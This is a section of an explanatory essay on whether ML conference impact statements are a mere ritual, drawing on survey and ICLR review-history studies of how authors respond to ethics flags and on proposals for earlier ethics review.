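### The complaint that statements are a ritual

Critics argue that authors write impact statements to satisfy a conference and then carry on as before. Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers and found that the great majority had spent less than two hours on their NeurIPS statement, and almost half had spent less than one.

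Conferences have also made it easy to write nothing of substance. ICML, another large machine learning conference, requires an impact statement, but its template offers text that authors may copy "verbatim". According to this text, the work may have many consequences, but the authors don't feel they must highlight any of them. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), which tests AI agents that build their own tools, still has the template's instructions to authors under the heading "Impact Statement".

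The strongest evidence for the complaint comes from Nishi and colleagues, who checked whether reviewers' objections changed the research itself. ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews even when it rejects a paper. Of 2,498 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later versions of these papers, confirmed 446 by reading them, and compared each with the original. In 217 cases they saw no change related to the concern, and in another 153 the authors had mainly changed how they described it. Only 76, or 17 percent, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by adding safety tests or removing details that identified people.

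Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Of the three authors who agreed to interviews, one said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared it to a "coin flip".

The researchers acknowledge that the 17 percent may be too low, because a team that abandoned its project after a flag would not appear in the sample. They did not confirm a later version for 1,411 flagged papers. If authors had abandoned 100 of those because of the flag, the share that responded with more than new wording would be 32 percent. The study also doesn't compare these responses with responses to technical criticism. If authors change their methods after only a fifth of technical objections, they treat ethical objections in much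 the same way.

The flags covered many subjects besides misuse, including privacy, fairness and the treatment of participants. Rewording the paper is a poor response to a reviewer who objects that participants never gave consent. But an added sentence may be all a reviewer could reasonably want if the objection is that a paper on a translation metric never mentions propaganda.

Defenders of impact statements can point to authors who took them seriously. Some wrote at length, and in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 16 percent sought help outside their team. Some supporters of the requirement said the most valuable part was thinking through the impact of their work. Statements also leave a public record, which made it possible to count how often authors deny harm, and the published ACL checklists will add to that record.

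The statements also take little time to write. At two hours each, the 1,898 statements from NeurIPS 2020 would have taken about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. That would be worthwhile if it prevented even one serious misuse. None of these studies shows that a statement has done so, but they weren't designed to, since they examined texts and opinions, not what malicious people did afterward.

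A better reply to the critics is that writing an impact statement matters less than when a team considers benefits and risks. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) advises teams to write down a system's benefits, risks, intended uses and harmful uses before doing much technical work. An impact statement can then report decisions the team has already made. ACL Rolling Review likewise encourages authors to read its checklist early because it may influence their research.

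Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences review ethical questions before authors submit a full paper, and that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose earlier flags. Disclosure would make it harder for authors to drop a promise after a rejection. For most text metrics, neither reform would change much, because the finished metric is about as harmless as the plan for it. An early review would be much more useful for a persuasion reward model, because it could come before the team decides whether to collect tens of thousands of records of what changes people's minds. Those records already exist by the time the team writes a paper.
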